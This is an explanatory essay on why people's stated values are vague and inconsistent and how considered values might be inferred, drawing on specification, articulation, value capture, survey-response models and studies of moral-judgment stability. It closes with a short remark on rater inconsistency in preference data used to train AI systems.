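# Why people's stated values are imprecise and inconsistent, and how their considered values can be inferred

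## Stated values, considered values and the ways they come apart

Most people can say what matters to them, such as honesty, family, health, fairness or freedom. These answers tend to be general, so they often don't settle what the person would want in a particular situation. Two answers that someone gives in good faith can also conflict when a situation involves both. Psychologists, economists, survey researchers and philosophers have all studied these problems, often using different terms. Some want to measure what people value in order to predict choices or set policy. Others want to know which of the values a person states should count as hers.

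A *stated value* here is what a person says matters to them, in general or in a particular case. A *considered value* is one that survives reflection. Theories differ on what kind of reflection is required, so there is no single agreed test for it. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting someone to express a value, from a survey question to a long interview.

An invented person, Ana, will help keep the distinctions clear. She works in a hospital's accounts office and has a younger brother and a mother who lives nearby. When people ask what she cares about, she says "I want my work to help people", "one should always tell the truth" and "family comes first", and she means all three.

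### Values, preferences, principles and case judgments

According to *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists regard values as abstract motivational goals that apply across situations. Schwartz (2022), who developed one of the field's main theories, lists six features. Values are beliefs tied to feelings, they refer to desirable goals, they apply beyond any one action or setting, and people use them as standards for judging acts, policies and each other. People also rank their values by importance, and the ranking among the values relevant to a situation guides what they do. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) notes that honesty, for example, can matter in a classroom, an office, a match or an election, and among strangers as well as friends and relatives. This breadth distinguishes a value from an attitude to one particular thing. It also allows imprecision,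 since a goal that covers so many settings can hardly specify what to do in each.

Schwartz adds that people are seldom conscious of their values' influence on everyday decisions. They become aware of their values when an action they are considering would serve one value they cherish but go against another. Ana may well have gone years without comparing truthfulness and family, because nothing had required her to.

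A preference is narrower than a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Ana prefers X to Y". "I would rather work at the clinic than at the insurance company" is a preference, but "I like the clinic" is not, because it doesn't compare the clinic with anything. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) argues that people have to build specific preferences out of more basic values because they cannot know what they want in all possible situations.

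A principle is a general statement about what is good, right or required, such as "One should always tell the truth". "I want my work to help people" reports an aim, and it becomes a principle only if Ana generalises it, for instance to "work that helps people is better than work that does not". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, one prominent view is that morally relevant considerations cannot be codified. If so, a person could have firm values but no correct principle to offer when asked for one.

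A case judgment is a verdict about one situation, such as "the cashier was wrong to keep quiet when I overpaid". One of the oldest examples of a case judgment used against a principle is in Plato's *Republic*, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*. Cephalus defines justice as speaking the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates replies that it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is no longer in his right mind. He concludes that it is not always right to repay a debt, at least not exactly when the owner demands it, but he does not deny that debts carry moral weight.

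### How a statement can be imprecise

Stated values are imprecise partly because single words are vague. "Family" clearly includes Ana's mother and clearly excludes her dentist, but her stepbrother's former wife is a borderline case, and there may be no further fact about her that settles it. "Help" is harder still because it comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, yet a person may clearly prefer the first to the last. The entry uses this example to question whether someone who is indifferent between each cup and the next must also be indifferent between the first and the last. The example also illustrates vagueness, because there is no sharp boundary where the coffee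 becomes sweet. Similarly, if each job in a row does patients very slightly less good than the last, there is no sharp boundary where the jobs stop counting as help.

A statement can also be incomplete even when its words are clear. "One should always tell the truth" leaves open whether Ana must volunteer truths or only avoid falsehoods, and whether she owes the truth to someone who has no business asking. "I want my work to help people" leaves out which people, how soon and how directly. An accountant who keeps a hospital solvent helps patients she will never meet, and Ana has not said whether that counts. Philosophers call adding such details *specification*. One can read Socrates' reply to Cephalus as a demand to specify when people should repay what they owe.

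"Family comes first" has a different gap. Ana has not said what family comes before, which might be truthfulness, her career, or only her hobbies. Decision theorists call preferences without such gaps *complete*, meaning that for any two options A and B, the person holds A to be at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both. In everyday life, few people have or need complete preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry points out, someone who must pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best has no reason to rank the other four.

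The entry then sorts missing rankings by how a person could fill them in. Sometimes there is exactly one way, because a ranking already exists and she would find it through introspection, inference or observation. Sometimes there are several ways, and nothing yet determines which she will take. Sometimes there is no way. For example, she may be unable to say whether losing the Giza pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, because she cannot compare the two losses.

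Finally, answers contain noise, which need not reflect anything in the values behind them. Suppose Ana rates the importance of helping others on a questionnaire, and ticks 6 on Monday and 5 on Thursday although nothing has changed in between. Averaging over many occasions would shrink this kind of error, but not every kind. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1988), distinguish the random error that a procedure causes by confusing people from the systematic error it causes by hinting at a correct response. A procedure can also push people into overly extreme judgments by suggesting that their opinions are clearer and more coherent than they are.

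Refusals are also hard to interpret. *What's bad is easy*, an article on taboo values, points out that someone who refuses to choose may be acting on a deeply held ethical standard, and then others ought to respect the refusal, or may find the question difficult or confusing and may want help with it. If Ana leaves a form blank when it asks how much money she would accept to miss her mother's birthday, the blank doesn't show which reason she had.

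### How statements can be inconsistent

People call several things "inconsistent", and logical contradiction is probably not the most common. Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true in any circumstances. Ana's three statements do not contradict each other. She would contradict herself if she added that there was nothing wrong with telling her grandmother she loved a scarf she disliked, because her rule contains the word "always" and so allows no exceptions. She would then have to amend the rule or take back what she said about the scarf.

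More often the statements are compatible, but circumstances prevent a person from following them all. Suppose that Ana's brother skips two days of work and asks her to tell his manager, who is about to phone, that he was ill. If putting family first means backing him up, she can follow one of her principles only by breaking another. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral dilemmas, called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Ana's rules are consistent in this sense, since she could follow both in a world where brothers never asked for alibis. According to the entry, this kind of consistency brings little comfort. A defence lawyer owes confidentiality to her client and candour to the court, and when the client has lied under oath, it does not help her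 to know that she could fulfil both duties in a world without perjury.

A little notation shows how far this is from contradiction. Write O(A) for "Ana ought to do A". The contradictory of O(A) is "it is not the case that Ana ought to do A", and nothing in the story of the phone call yields that. The story yields O(A), O(B) and the fact that she cannot do both. To derive a contradiction one has to add two assumptions:

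- If Ana ought to do A and ought to do B, then she ought to do both A and B.
- If Ana ought to do something, then she can do it.

The first assumption implies that Ana ought to do both, but the second implies that this is false, because she cannot do both. Some philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas reject the first assumption, and some reject the second. Many of their opponents keep both assumptions and deny that both duties bind her in the end.

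"I want my work to help people" and "family comes first" can conflict in the same way. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to fight, but he lived with his mother and was her one consolation. Staying would almost certainly do her some good, while fighting might contribute to something much larger or achieve nothing. Ana would face a milder version of this conflict if a relief organisation offered her a post abroad while her mother was ill.

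People can also give inconsistent answers to questions that should be equivalent. Suppose Ana has job offers from a clinic and an insurance company. She tells one friend she would take the clinic job, but when another asks how much money would make up for losing each offer, she names a larger sum for the insurance job. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviews experiments with this pattern in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one experiment, people chose between improved air quality and an upgraded computer and also gave a cash equivalent for each. Of these people, 41% chose the air but gave the computer the higher cash value. Neither of Ana's answers need break any principle she holds, but under theories of rational choice, a preference should not depend on which of two equivalent questions is used to elicit it.

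A person's feelings may also conflict with what she says. If Ana covers for her brother and is simply glad about it afterwards, she may be ambivalent about truthfulness, or she may value it fully and have failed to live up to it. An observer can't tell which from the feeling alone. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the philosopher Valerie Tiberius's book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* raises this question about feelings that stay at odds with a person's judgment.

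Imprecision can hide an inconsistency for a long time. Until Ana decides whether silence counts as a failure to tell the truth, she can hope to satisfy both principles by letting the phone ring. If she decides that it does, her principles openly conflict; otherwise, she may have avoided a conflict. Making a principle more precise can therefore expose a conflict or remove one, and it is hard to know beforehand which.

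### Three pictures of a real value

How an observer should interpret Ana's conflict depends on what we take real values to be. Slovic opens his review with a passage in which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compare theories of value to baseball umpires. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third insists that they are nothing until he calls them. The first two disagree about how reliable they are, but both think there is a correct call. The first is like a person who perceives his values as he might a body temperature, possibly with some bias, and the second is like a person who knows his values as he knows the multiplication table.

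Both of these umpires assume that a person already has the value and only has to report it. We can call this the *reporting picture*. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein describe it as an article of faith among researchers who study value and choice that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can elicit even if nobody has yet put them into words. A questionnaire would then record values without changing them, and a conflict between two statements would be a reporting error. Perhaps Ana values telling the truth unless her family would suffer badly for it, and each of her general statements was a rough attempt at saying so. Or perhaps she has two competing values and left out how much each weighs. Either way, the remedy is better measurement, with plainer questions and more of them.

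The last umpire holds the *construction picture*, on which people form many of their values and preferences while answering questions. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms in this way instead of retrieving it from memory. On this view, before the manager phoned, there was no fact about whether her brother's job mattered more to Ana than avoiding a lie. Her statements conflict because she had not yet formed that value, and neither statement need be a mistake. More careful questioning cannot uncover an answer she has not formed, but it may well lead her to form one, which the questioner will have helped to shape. Slovic quotes a proposal that designers of surveys on environmental values should work as architects who build a defensible expression of value, and not as archaeologists who uncover one. The picture has stronger and weaker versions. If Fischhoff and colleagues are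 right that people build specific preferences from more basic values, Ana may have already valued loyalty and honesty before the call and formed only her verdict during it.

On the *reflection picture*, which none of the umpires represents, a person's real values are those she would hold after suitable reflection, whatever she reports now. Philosophers disagree about what makes reflection suitable. For defenders of reflective equilibrium, her real values are those she would hold once her principles and her judgments about cases fit together. On full-information accounts, they are what she would want if she were fully informed and rational. On any such view, both of Ana's conflicting statements are provisional, and the conflict shows her where she has more thinking to do. She might end up attaching conditions to one of them or giving one up.

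Something similar happened at two public forums on long-term energy policy in West Germany. Selected members of the public gave their values both informally and through a formal model based on several attributes of each option. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* reports that the two sets of values conflicted substantially, and that the participants were eager and able to resolve the inconsistencies. This result fits the reflection picture well. It does not rule out the other pictures, because one could also describe the participants as correcting errors in their first reports, or as making up their minds with the researchers' help.

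Laboratory results are also open to more than one interpretation. People sometimes choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. According to Slovic, economists eventually eliminated these reversals by using market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. On the reporting picture, practice removed the error from participants' reports of a stable preference. On the construction picture, participants built a consistent preference because inconsistency was costing them money. Someone who holds the reflection picture would want to know whether participants had reconsidered the gambles or only learned to avoid the penalties.

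The pictures also lead to different expectations about missing rankings. If Ana's values are already in her, there should be one correct way to complete her ranking of truthfulness and family. If she makes them as she answers, there may be several, and the one she reaches could depend on whether her brother or his manager phones first. The reflection picture is compatible with both outcomes. It also allows that Ana might know every relevant fact, think for as long as she likes, and still be unable to rank truthfulness and family.

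## Putting a vague conviction into exact words

Ana's conviction "I want my work to help people" is too vague to guide a choice between jobs. To make it more precise, she would list the gaps in it, draft a clause to fill each one, and check that the result is still a version of what she said. Without that check, she could end up with a precise statement of a different aim, such as "I want my work to pay at least what I earn now."

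### Adding clauses to a general aim

The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a standard for this check in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), the paper that gave specification its name. He wrote about norms, a term that covers ends to pursue as well as rules about what to do, so his standard applies to Ana's aim. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, sets out his definition. One norm specifies another if it meets three conditions:

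- **Narrowing.** Whatever satisfies the specific norm also satisfies the general one, when we read both as if they allowed no exceptions.
- **Substance.** The specific norm adds clauses about what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom. Changing the logical form, for instance from "all" to "some", is not enough, and neither is carving out an exception.
- **Relevance.** The added clauses bear on the norm and are not extraneous riders.

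In Furlan's example from medical ethics, "respect autonomy" becomes the more specific norm of respecting patients' autonomy by following the advance directives they made while competent, once they are no longer competent. This norm specifies whose autonomy to respect, how and when, and a doctor who follows it is still respecting autonomy.

Ana could fill the gaps in her own aim in at least two ways:

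- "I want my work to relieve the suffering of patients I meet, by looking after them in person."
- "I want my work to prevent disease in poor countries over the coming decades, by keeping the finances of health programmes sound."

Both sentences meet Richardson's conditions. They narrow her original conviction, since a job that relieves patients' suffering helps people, and so does a job that prevents disease. The clauses they add, including the time span in the sentence about disease, are relevant because they concern whom she helps and how.

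Other candidates fail. "I want patients to be grateful for my work" does not meet the narrowing condition, because patients can be grateful for a useless treatment. "I want my work to help people unless it pays badly" only adds an exception. "I want my work to help people whose surnames begin with M" is narrower than the original and says whom she would help, but a surname's initial normally has nothing to do with helping.

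The two successful versions lead to different careers. If Ana adopts the one about patients, she has a reason to leave the accounts office and train as a nurse. If she adopts the one about disease, she should keep her profession and look for a finance post in, say, a vaccination programme. Every job that satisfies either version helps people, but each version also allows some jobs that the other rules out. Richardson's conditions therefore give Ana no way to choose between them, and neither does her original sentence, which could mean either.

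She may still have meant one of them. If she has daydreamed about hospital wards for years, the daydreams are some evidence for the nursing version that her sentence doesn't provide. If she had never thought about the difference, there may be no fact about which version she meant. Furlan raises the same difficulty for specification in general. People can specify a norm in many ways, and he thinks the method's supporters have not yet fully shown how to compare rival results.

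Furlan also objects that Richardson wants specification both to respect the content of the original norm and to change it, which Furlan considers incompatible. Ana's two versions suggest that a specification can do both, since each keeps the requirement that her work help people and adds one that the original did not contain. But if keeping that requirement is enough to respect the original norm, then opposing versions can both respect it, and Ana can't defend her choice between them by pointing to her original words.

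The new clauses are also vague. For example, it is unclear whether a nurse on a telephone helpline meets her patients. Furlan cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that language by its nature leaves every rule somewhat open, so applying it takes judgment. John McDowell, another philosopher Furlan discusses, goes further. He thinks that if someone reduces her idea of virtue to a code, however carefully, there will be cases where applying the code mechanically strikes her as wrong, and not necessarily because she has changed her mind. Suppose Ana adopts the nursing version and a hospice then offers her a job training its volunteers. She would meet few patients, yet she may feel at once that this is the kind of help she had in mind, in which case her conviction covered something her sentence left out.

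### Whether wording a value changes it

Suppose Ana reads both versions and says of the nursing one, "Yes, that's what I meant." If stating a value only reports it, she has recognised a value she already had. On Charles Taylor's account in *What Is Human Agency?* (1985), she has also partly changed that value.

Taylor starts from Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting to care less about money. On this view, people judge some of their desires worthier than others. Taylor calls the background distinctions between higher and lower worth *strong evaluations*. According to *Strong Evaluations*, he thinks that the power to evaluate our desires is what is distinctively human and that the content of these evaluations defines a person's sense of who she is.

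In a passage quoted by Carrigan (2022), Taylor says that when people put a vague or confused desire or aspiration into words, they shape their sense of what they want and what is important to them. If Ana calls a table brown, her description doesn't change the table. But her wish to help people was never as definite as the table, so in Taylor's view, putting it into words helps shape her sense of what she wants.

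This could mean two things, because Taylor counts a description as simple only if it changes neither what the object is nor how it is evident to us. Ana's words might change the value itself, or they might only make it clearer to her. Someone who thinks articulation only describes a value can still accept that words make it clearer, just as a patient may notice a pain more once a doctor has named it. The disagreement is about whether the value itself changes. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, complains that Taylor relies on articulation throughout his work but explains it far too little, which makes it hard to say how large a change he has in mind.

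Taylor does not think Ana can make her value whatever she likes. As Luc Middelkoop explains, he rejects Sartre's theory of radical choice, in which each person determines the meaning of the world by choosing what to do, because a person can only make such a choice on the basis of strong evaluations she already has. This applies to Sartre's student, whose choice was hard only because his mother and the war both mattered to him beforehand. Similarly, Ana can get her wording wrong, because it has to fit something that was there before it.

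We can test the two views by imagining that a friend at first shows Ana only one version. If she would accept the nursing version and reject the finance version whichever she heard first, she already had a value that favoured nursing and was reporting it. If she would have accepted whichever version came first, her aim was open between them and the wording helped to settle it. Both seem possible, perhaps even in the same person for different values.

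Some research on environmental values suggests that people have more values to report than they usually manage to express. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, starts from the premise that people struggle to voice ethical values because they lack opportunities to express them, not because they lack the values. A survey that asks how much someone would pay to protect a forest gives them little chance to say that the forest is sacred. Satterfield gave 60 people one short story each about the dispute over logging in the Pacific Northwest and asked them to describe and explain their emotional responses. In another task, 48 people had to resolve a conflict over a rare pine. Its inner bark contained a substance that sent half of patients with certain cancers into remission, but harvesting it would wipe out the species. The tasks helped people articulate a broader range of values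 unconnected with cost or usefulness, and worked best when the material was emotionally subtle. We would expect this if people already had these values and lacked only a way to express them. But a moving story may also lead someone to form a value while writing about it, so the results don't prove that people were only reporting values they already held.

### Values without reasons, and judgments without principles

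Experiments can show more directly whether putting a value into words changes it. If Ana had always had good reasons for valuing helpfulness, she should learn nothing new by listing them, and should rate its importance about the same afterwards. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that most people have few arguments ready to support their values, because values are cultural truisms, meaning beliefs that people widely share and rarely question.

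In the first of three experiments, participants' values changed when they analysed their reasons for them. In the second, Maio and Olson gave some participants cognitive support for their values, meaning considerations in their favour. Analysing reasons changed values only among participants who had not received this support, so the change depended on people having to come up with the reasons unaided.

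This fits Taylor's claim that putting values into words affects them, though the participants were explaining why they held a value, not what it meant. Ratings are also only indirect evidence of values, so people may have held the same values and reported them differently. In the third experiment, value ratings made after the analysis predicted relevant attitudes less well than ratings made before it, but only among high self-monitors, who readily adjust how they present themselves to suit the situation. If giving reasons had uncovered what these people valued all along, their later ratings should have predicted their attitudes at least as well as their earlier ones. Perhaps they settled on reasons that sounded good and adjusted their ratings to match. Because low self-monitors showed no such decline, the result is not a general argument against thinking about one's reasons.

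People can also hold firm convictions without being able to state the principle behind them. For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues put moral dilemmas on a public website between September 2003 and January 2004. About 5,000 people from 120 countries responded, with a strong bias towards English-speaking countries. The researchers tested whether people's judgments followed the *principle of double effect*, under which it may be permissible to harm one person for a greater good if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if it is a necessary means to that good.

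In one dilemma, Denise is a passenger on a runaway train that is about to hit five people, and she can turn it onto a side track where it will hit one. In another, Frank is standing on a footbridge and can save the five by shoving a heavy man into the train's path. Of the people who saw Denise's case first, 89% judged her act permissible, compared with 11% who judged Frank's act permissible among those who saw his case first. Double effect would explain the gap, but so would a rule against creating a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one, or a rule against harming someone by direct physical contact.

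The researchers therefore wrote a closely matched pair in which two men, Ned and Oscar, each throw a switch that saves five people but kills one man. Ned's plan works only because the train hits the man, while Oscar foresees that the train will hit him but doesn't need it to. Here 56% judged Ned's act permissible and 72% judged Oscar's so. The difference is much smaller, but double effect explains it and the other two rules do not.

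Hauser and colleagues then asked people who had approved of Denise's act but not of Frank's to justify judging the two differently. They counted a justification as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the cases and claimed that the judgment rested on it. This was a generous standard, since even the fact that Denise is a woman and Frank a man would have passed. The researchers set aside 267 of the 597 people, who had left a blank or added assumptions to the story. Of the other 330, 70% gave insufficient justifications. Some wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others counted lives in Denise's case and said that killing is wrong in Frank's, without explaining why the number of lives no longer mattered.

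Few people judged Ned and Oscar differently when they read both cases in one session. To find more people who did, the researchers wrote to participants who had seen only one of the cases, on average 20 weeks after the first test. Of the 207 who replied, a third approved of Oscar's act but not of Ned's. After exclusions, 23 justifications remained, and 20 of them were insufficient.

These exclusions are a weakness. For instance, the researchers discarded the answer that a man's body cannot stop a train, and they cite other work suggesting that people add such assumptions because they cannot account for their judgments. But someone who really doubts that a body can stop a train has a good reason to condemn what Frank does, and leaving her out makes people look less articulate than they are. Even if all 267 discarded answers had been good, nearly two in five people would still have failed to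 name a difference between Denise's case and Frank's. It is less certain that double effect guides them, because the principle fits the answers of a group, and an individual may have had something else in mind.

The study also complicates Taylor's claim. People who had read moral philosophy gave sufficient justifications more often than those who had not (41% versus 27%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they judged the paired cases differently. Philosophical training may have given people words for their judgments without changing the judgments much, which fits the reporting view better. But judgments about trains differ greatly from the aspirations Taylor had in mind, and a person's sense of what her working life is for may be easier to reshape.

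### When the exact version takes over

If Ana does find a precise statement that fits her, she may start to follow its wording and lose sight of the value she meant it to express. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long-planned European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

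Nguyen defines *value capture* as a process in which an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, her surroundings present her with an explicit expression of some value, typically simplified, standardised or quantified, and this expression, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life. He has since written a book, *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which he defines the term more briefly, saying that "the simplified version takes over".

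Someone can use a measure without being captured by it. She can aim at a step count for a few months, ask whether she feels any better, and drop the target if she doesn't. Capture can also be hard to notice in oneself. Ana might still say that she wants to help people, and mean it, while judging each week by how many patients she got through. Nguyen calls this *application capture*, because Ana keeps her general value and takes from the metric only her way of telling whether she has lived up to it.

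His main example comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants had to compare schools with different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or social activism, which often made them reflect on what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants chose by rank. Some did this because employers care about rank, but Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed to care about rank itself. Many schools with distinctive missions fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants as a result, and most have since reorganised themselves around the ranking formula.

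Nguyen thinks a better formula would not solve the problem, because large institutions need measures that strangers can apply in the same way without local knowledge, and such measures leave out the details that would fit them to a particular place. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, and a hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on. It was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so only people who knew the district could say how large it was. A distant official can manage acres much more easily, but an acre may or may not feed a family.

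Nguyen combines this with the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people improve their values. People try out a goal, notice whether living by it leaves them engaged or bored, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and he flourished. Someone who adopts an institution's metric as it stands cannot adjust it like this, so it is likely to suit her less well, even if she chose it freely. Nguyen allows that adopting such a metric may sometimes be worthwhile, but he claims that people tend to see the benefits more clearly than the drawbacks.

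The argument counts against standardised statements more than against exact ones. One of Nguyen's policies is to exercise each day until he gets a certain warm and cheerful feeling. He can follow it consistently, although no institution could write it into its rules. Ana's nursing version is similar, since she wrote it herself and can rewrite it. However, statements that people draft for themselves can also lose detail if a large group has to share them. Nguyen helped set targets for defending the humanities at his university, and the group settled on 5% more faculty posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to push for creative work, but nobody had a way to track it over the years.

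But other people cannot check or share a value that nobody has stated. If Ana never says what counts as helping, almost any job will satisfy her, and a friend can't point out that she has drifted from what she wanted. Satterfield makes a similar point about public decisions, arguing that when ordinary people have no good way to say what they value in nature, others misrepresent them, or officials and experts decide without them. Nguyen concedes that reducing carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates calls for clear shared targets, and he proposes a *value federalism* in which people set some values at the largest scale, some in small communities and some individually.

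A warning isn't enough to keep people from taking a simple measure too seriously. The United Nations committee that created the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, issued it with a long report calling the ranking a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, most readers ignored the report, and governments became intent on improving their rank even though no concrete reward depended on it.

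A person who keeps revising her statement of what she values is better protected, but she needs evidence to guide the revisions. Ana may be unable to state her fuller value, much as people in the trolley study could not state their principles. She can still notice that a year of caring for patients has left her bored, or that she envies a colleague who does the accounts for a vaccination programme. Either reaction is a reason to reconsider what she meant by helping. If she looks only at how many patients she has seen, she may miss both reactions, because that number can rise every month while she grows more bored.

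## How the question shapes the answer

Ana can also learn about her values by answering questions, whether they come from a friend, a survey or herself. Suppose the hospital surveys its staff about a proposal to tell patients of every mistake in their care, including harmless ones. She reaches her answer in two steps. First, some considerations come to mind, such as a patient's claim to the truth or the worry that news of a harmless mistake would cause, and they leave her with an overall impression of the proposal. Then she converts that impression to the form's scale, which might be yes or no, a number from 1 to 7, or a sum of money. Either step can go differently on another day or with another form, even if she still cares about the same things.

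### What comes to mind

How much work the first step involves depends on how much Ana had settled before anyone asked. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two opposite views of how much people have settled in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). On a philosophy of *articulated values*, people already have views on almost any question a researcher might ask, and they report them. On a philosophy of *basic values*, people have settled views only on familiar questions and construct the rest. Fischhoff and colleagues note that people look for cues while they work out an answer, and that the wording of the question is an obvious source.

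Both views could be true of Ana. She knows from long experience how she likes her coffee, and no reasonable wording will change her answer. But she may never have thought about harmless medical mistakes, so she has to construct a preference when she takes the survey. The two views call for different precautions. If she already has a preference, background about lawsuits and anxious patients can only distort her report of it, but if she has to construct one, then without that background she may overlook something she would have cared about.

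Political scientists had long known that many people change their answers from one interview to the next, and that trivial changes to a questionnaire can change the results. They usually treated both as measurement error. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explained both with one model. In their model, most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, rather than opinions as specific as typical survey questions. People answer by averaging over the considerations that come to mind, which depend partly on chance and partly on what they have thought about recently. When interviewers invited people to talk through standard policy questions, people regularly raised considerations on both sides, which supports the assumption that they hold opposing ones.

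A small calculation shows how unstable the answers could be. Suppose 60% of Ana's considerations favour telling patients, three come to mind, and each is an independent draw. She says yes if at least two of the three favour the proposal:

P(yes) = 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If another interviewer asks a month later and she draws afresh, her two answers agree when both are yes or both are no:

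P(same answer) = 0.648² + 0.352² ≈ 0.54

Ana's answers in the two interviews therefore match only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. Nothing in her has changed, so someone who heard "yes" in March and "no" in April would be wrong to conclude that she had changed her mind. They would also be wrong to conclude that she had no relevant values, because the balance of 60 to 40 is a fact about her.

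Thinking longer would make her answers a little more consistent. If nine considerations came to mind, she would say yes 73% of the time and her answers would agree 61% of the time. Being less torn would help much more. If 90% of her considerations favoured the proposal and only three came to mind, her answers would agree 95% of the time. Under this model, people's answers should therefore be unstable mainly on questions on which they are torn.

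The model also explains why wording matters. A question that mentions lawsuits makes Ana more likely to think of lawsuits. If this reduced the favourable share of the considerations she draws on from 60% to 40%, her chance of saying yes would fall from 0.648 to 0.352. The model therefore fits the weaker version of the construction picture, in which she forms only her verdict during the interview.

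People's considerations are unlikely to be independent, since one thought often prompts another. Some opinions may not fit the model at all. Zaller later wrote that the fuller version in his 1992 book explains attitudes that follow political elites but leaves out others that are less conventional and harder to shape.

### Asking the same question again

People's moral judgments also change when researchers repeat a question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could save five people by causing one person's death. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, and rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with only the characters' names changed. The correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. On average, 49% of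 participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, typically by about two points, and 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. Across the six dilemmas, 54% reversed at least one verdict.

Reversals were most common (20%) when someone could divert poisonous gas from a room of five workers to a room with one. They were least common (8%) when a surgeon could kill a patient and give the organs to five others. The sampling model would explain the difference if more people feel torn about the gas than about the surgeon.

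It is reasonable to change your mind when you have a good reason, and we would expect such a change to last. But when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the participants a third time, those who had already changed a rating were more likely than others to change it again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the scenarios or discussing them had changed their mind, and they made about a sixth of the changes.

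*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same survey, found that changes in ratings tended to reverse. A regression relating shifts between the first two sessions to shifts between the last two gave a coefficient of −0.39. If each rating were a fixed value plus an independent random error, the expected coefficient would be −0.5, because a rating that is too high by chance in the second session will usually have risen before it and will usually fall after it. Lasting, independent changes of mind would give a coefficient near 0. The result is closer to what random variation around a fixed value would produce, but that variation need not be error in the ordinary sense. If the sampling model is right, Ana's balance of considerations stays fixed while the ones she happens to think of vary. Rehren also warns that these tests cannot rule out that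 people had good reasons for the changes, because someone might change her verdict for a reason and change it back after more thought.

General principles seem no more stable than verdicts about cases. Rehren looked at data on statements such as "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal." Between 13% and 20% of 127 respondents, depending on the area of morality, switched between agreeing and disagreeing over about two and a half years. That is close to the reversal rate for the dilemmas over one week. If gradual changes in values caused most reversals, the longer gap should produce many more of them. The comparison is only suggestive because the people and questions differed.

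Careless answers must cause some instability, but studies of kidney allocation suggest they don't explain all of it. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating six of the pairs over up to ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, with 82 participants, people gave the same answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney. When the group was divided, participants gave their own more frequent answer only 86% to 88% of the time on average. They had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time, so the inconsistency was probably not just due to misclicks.

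Under the sampling model, if a person's considerations favoured one patient by three to one and three of them came to mind each time she chose, she would choose that patient 84% of the time. That would produce about this much instability. Many other models would fit too, but they must also explain why the same people were so consistent about the easy pairs.

Part of the variation may be real change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answer to a repeated pair of patients between 6% and 20% of the time on average. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session. Each person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which we would not expect if the noise were the same in every session. Some participants came to rely on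 fewer facts about the patients, while others varied in no clear direction. But if a participant ends up looking only at the years of life a transplant would add, her choices may not show whether she has decided that nothing else should count or is just tired of reading eight facts about each patient.

Keswani and colleagues study this because developers may train AI systems on moral choices that they collect only once. A similar problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of the models' outputs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that excluding only the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for nearly one prompt in five.

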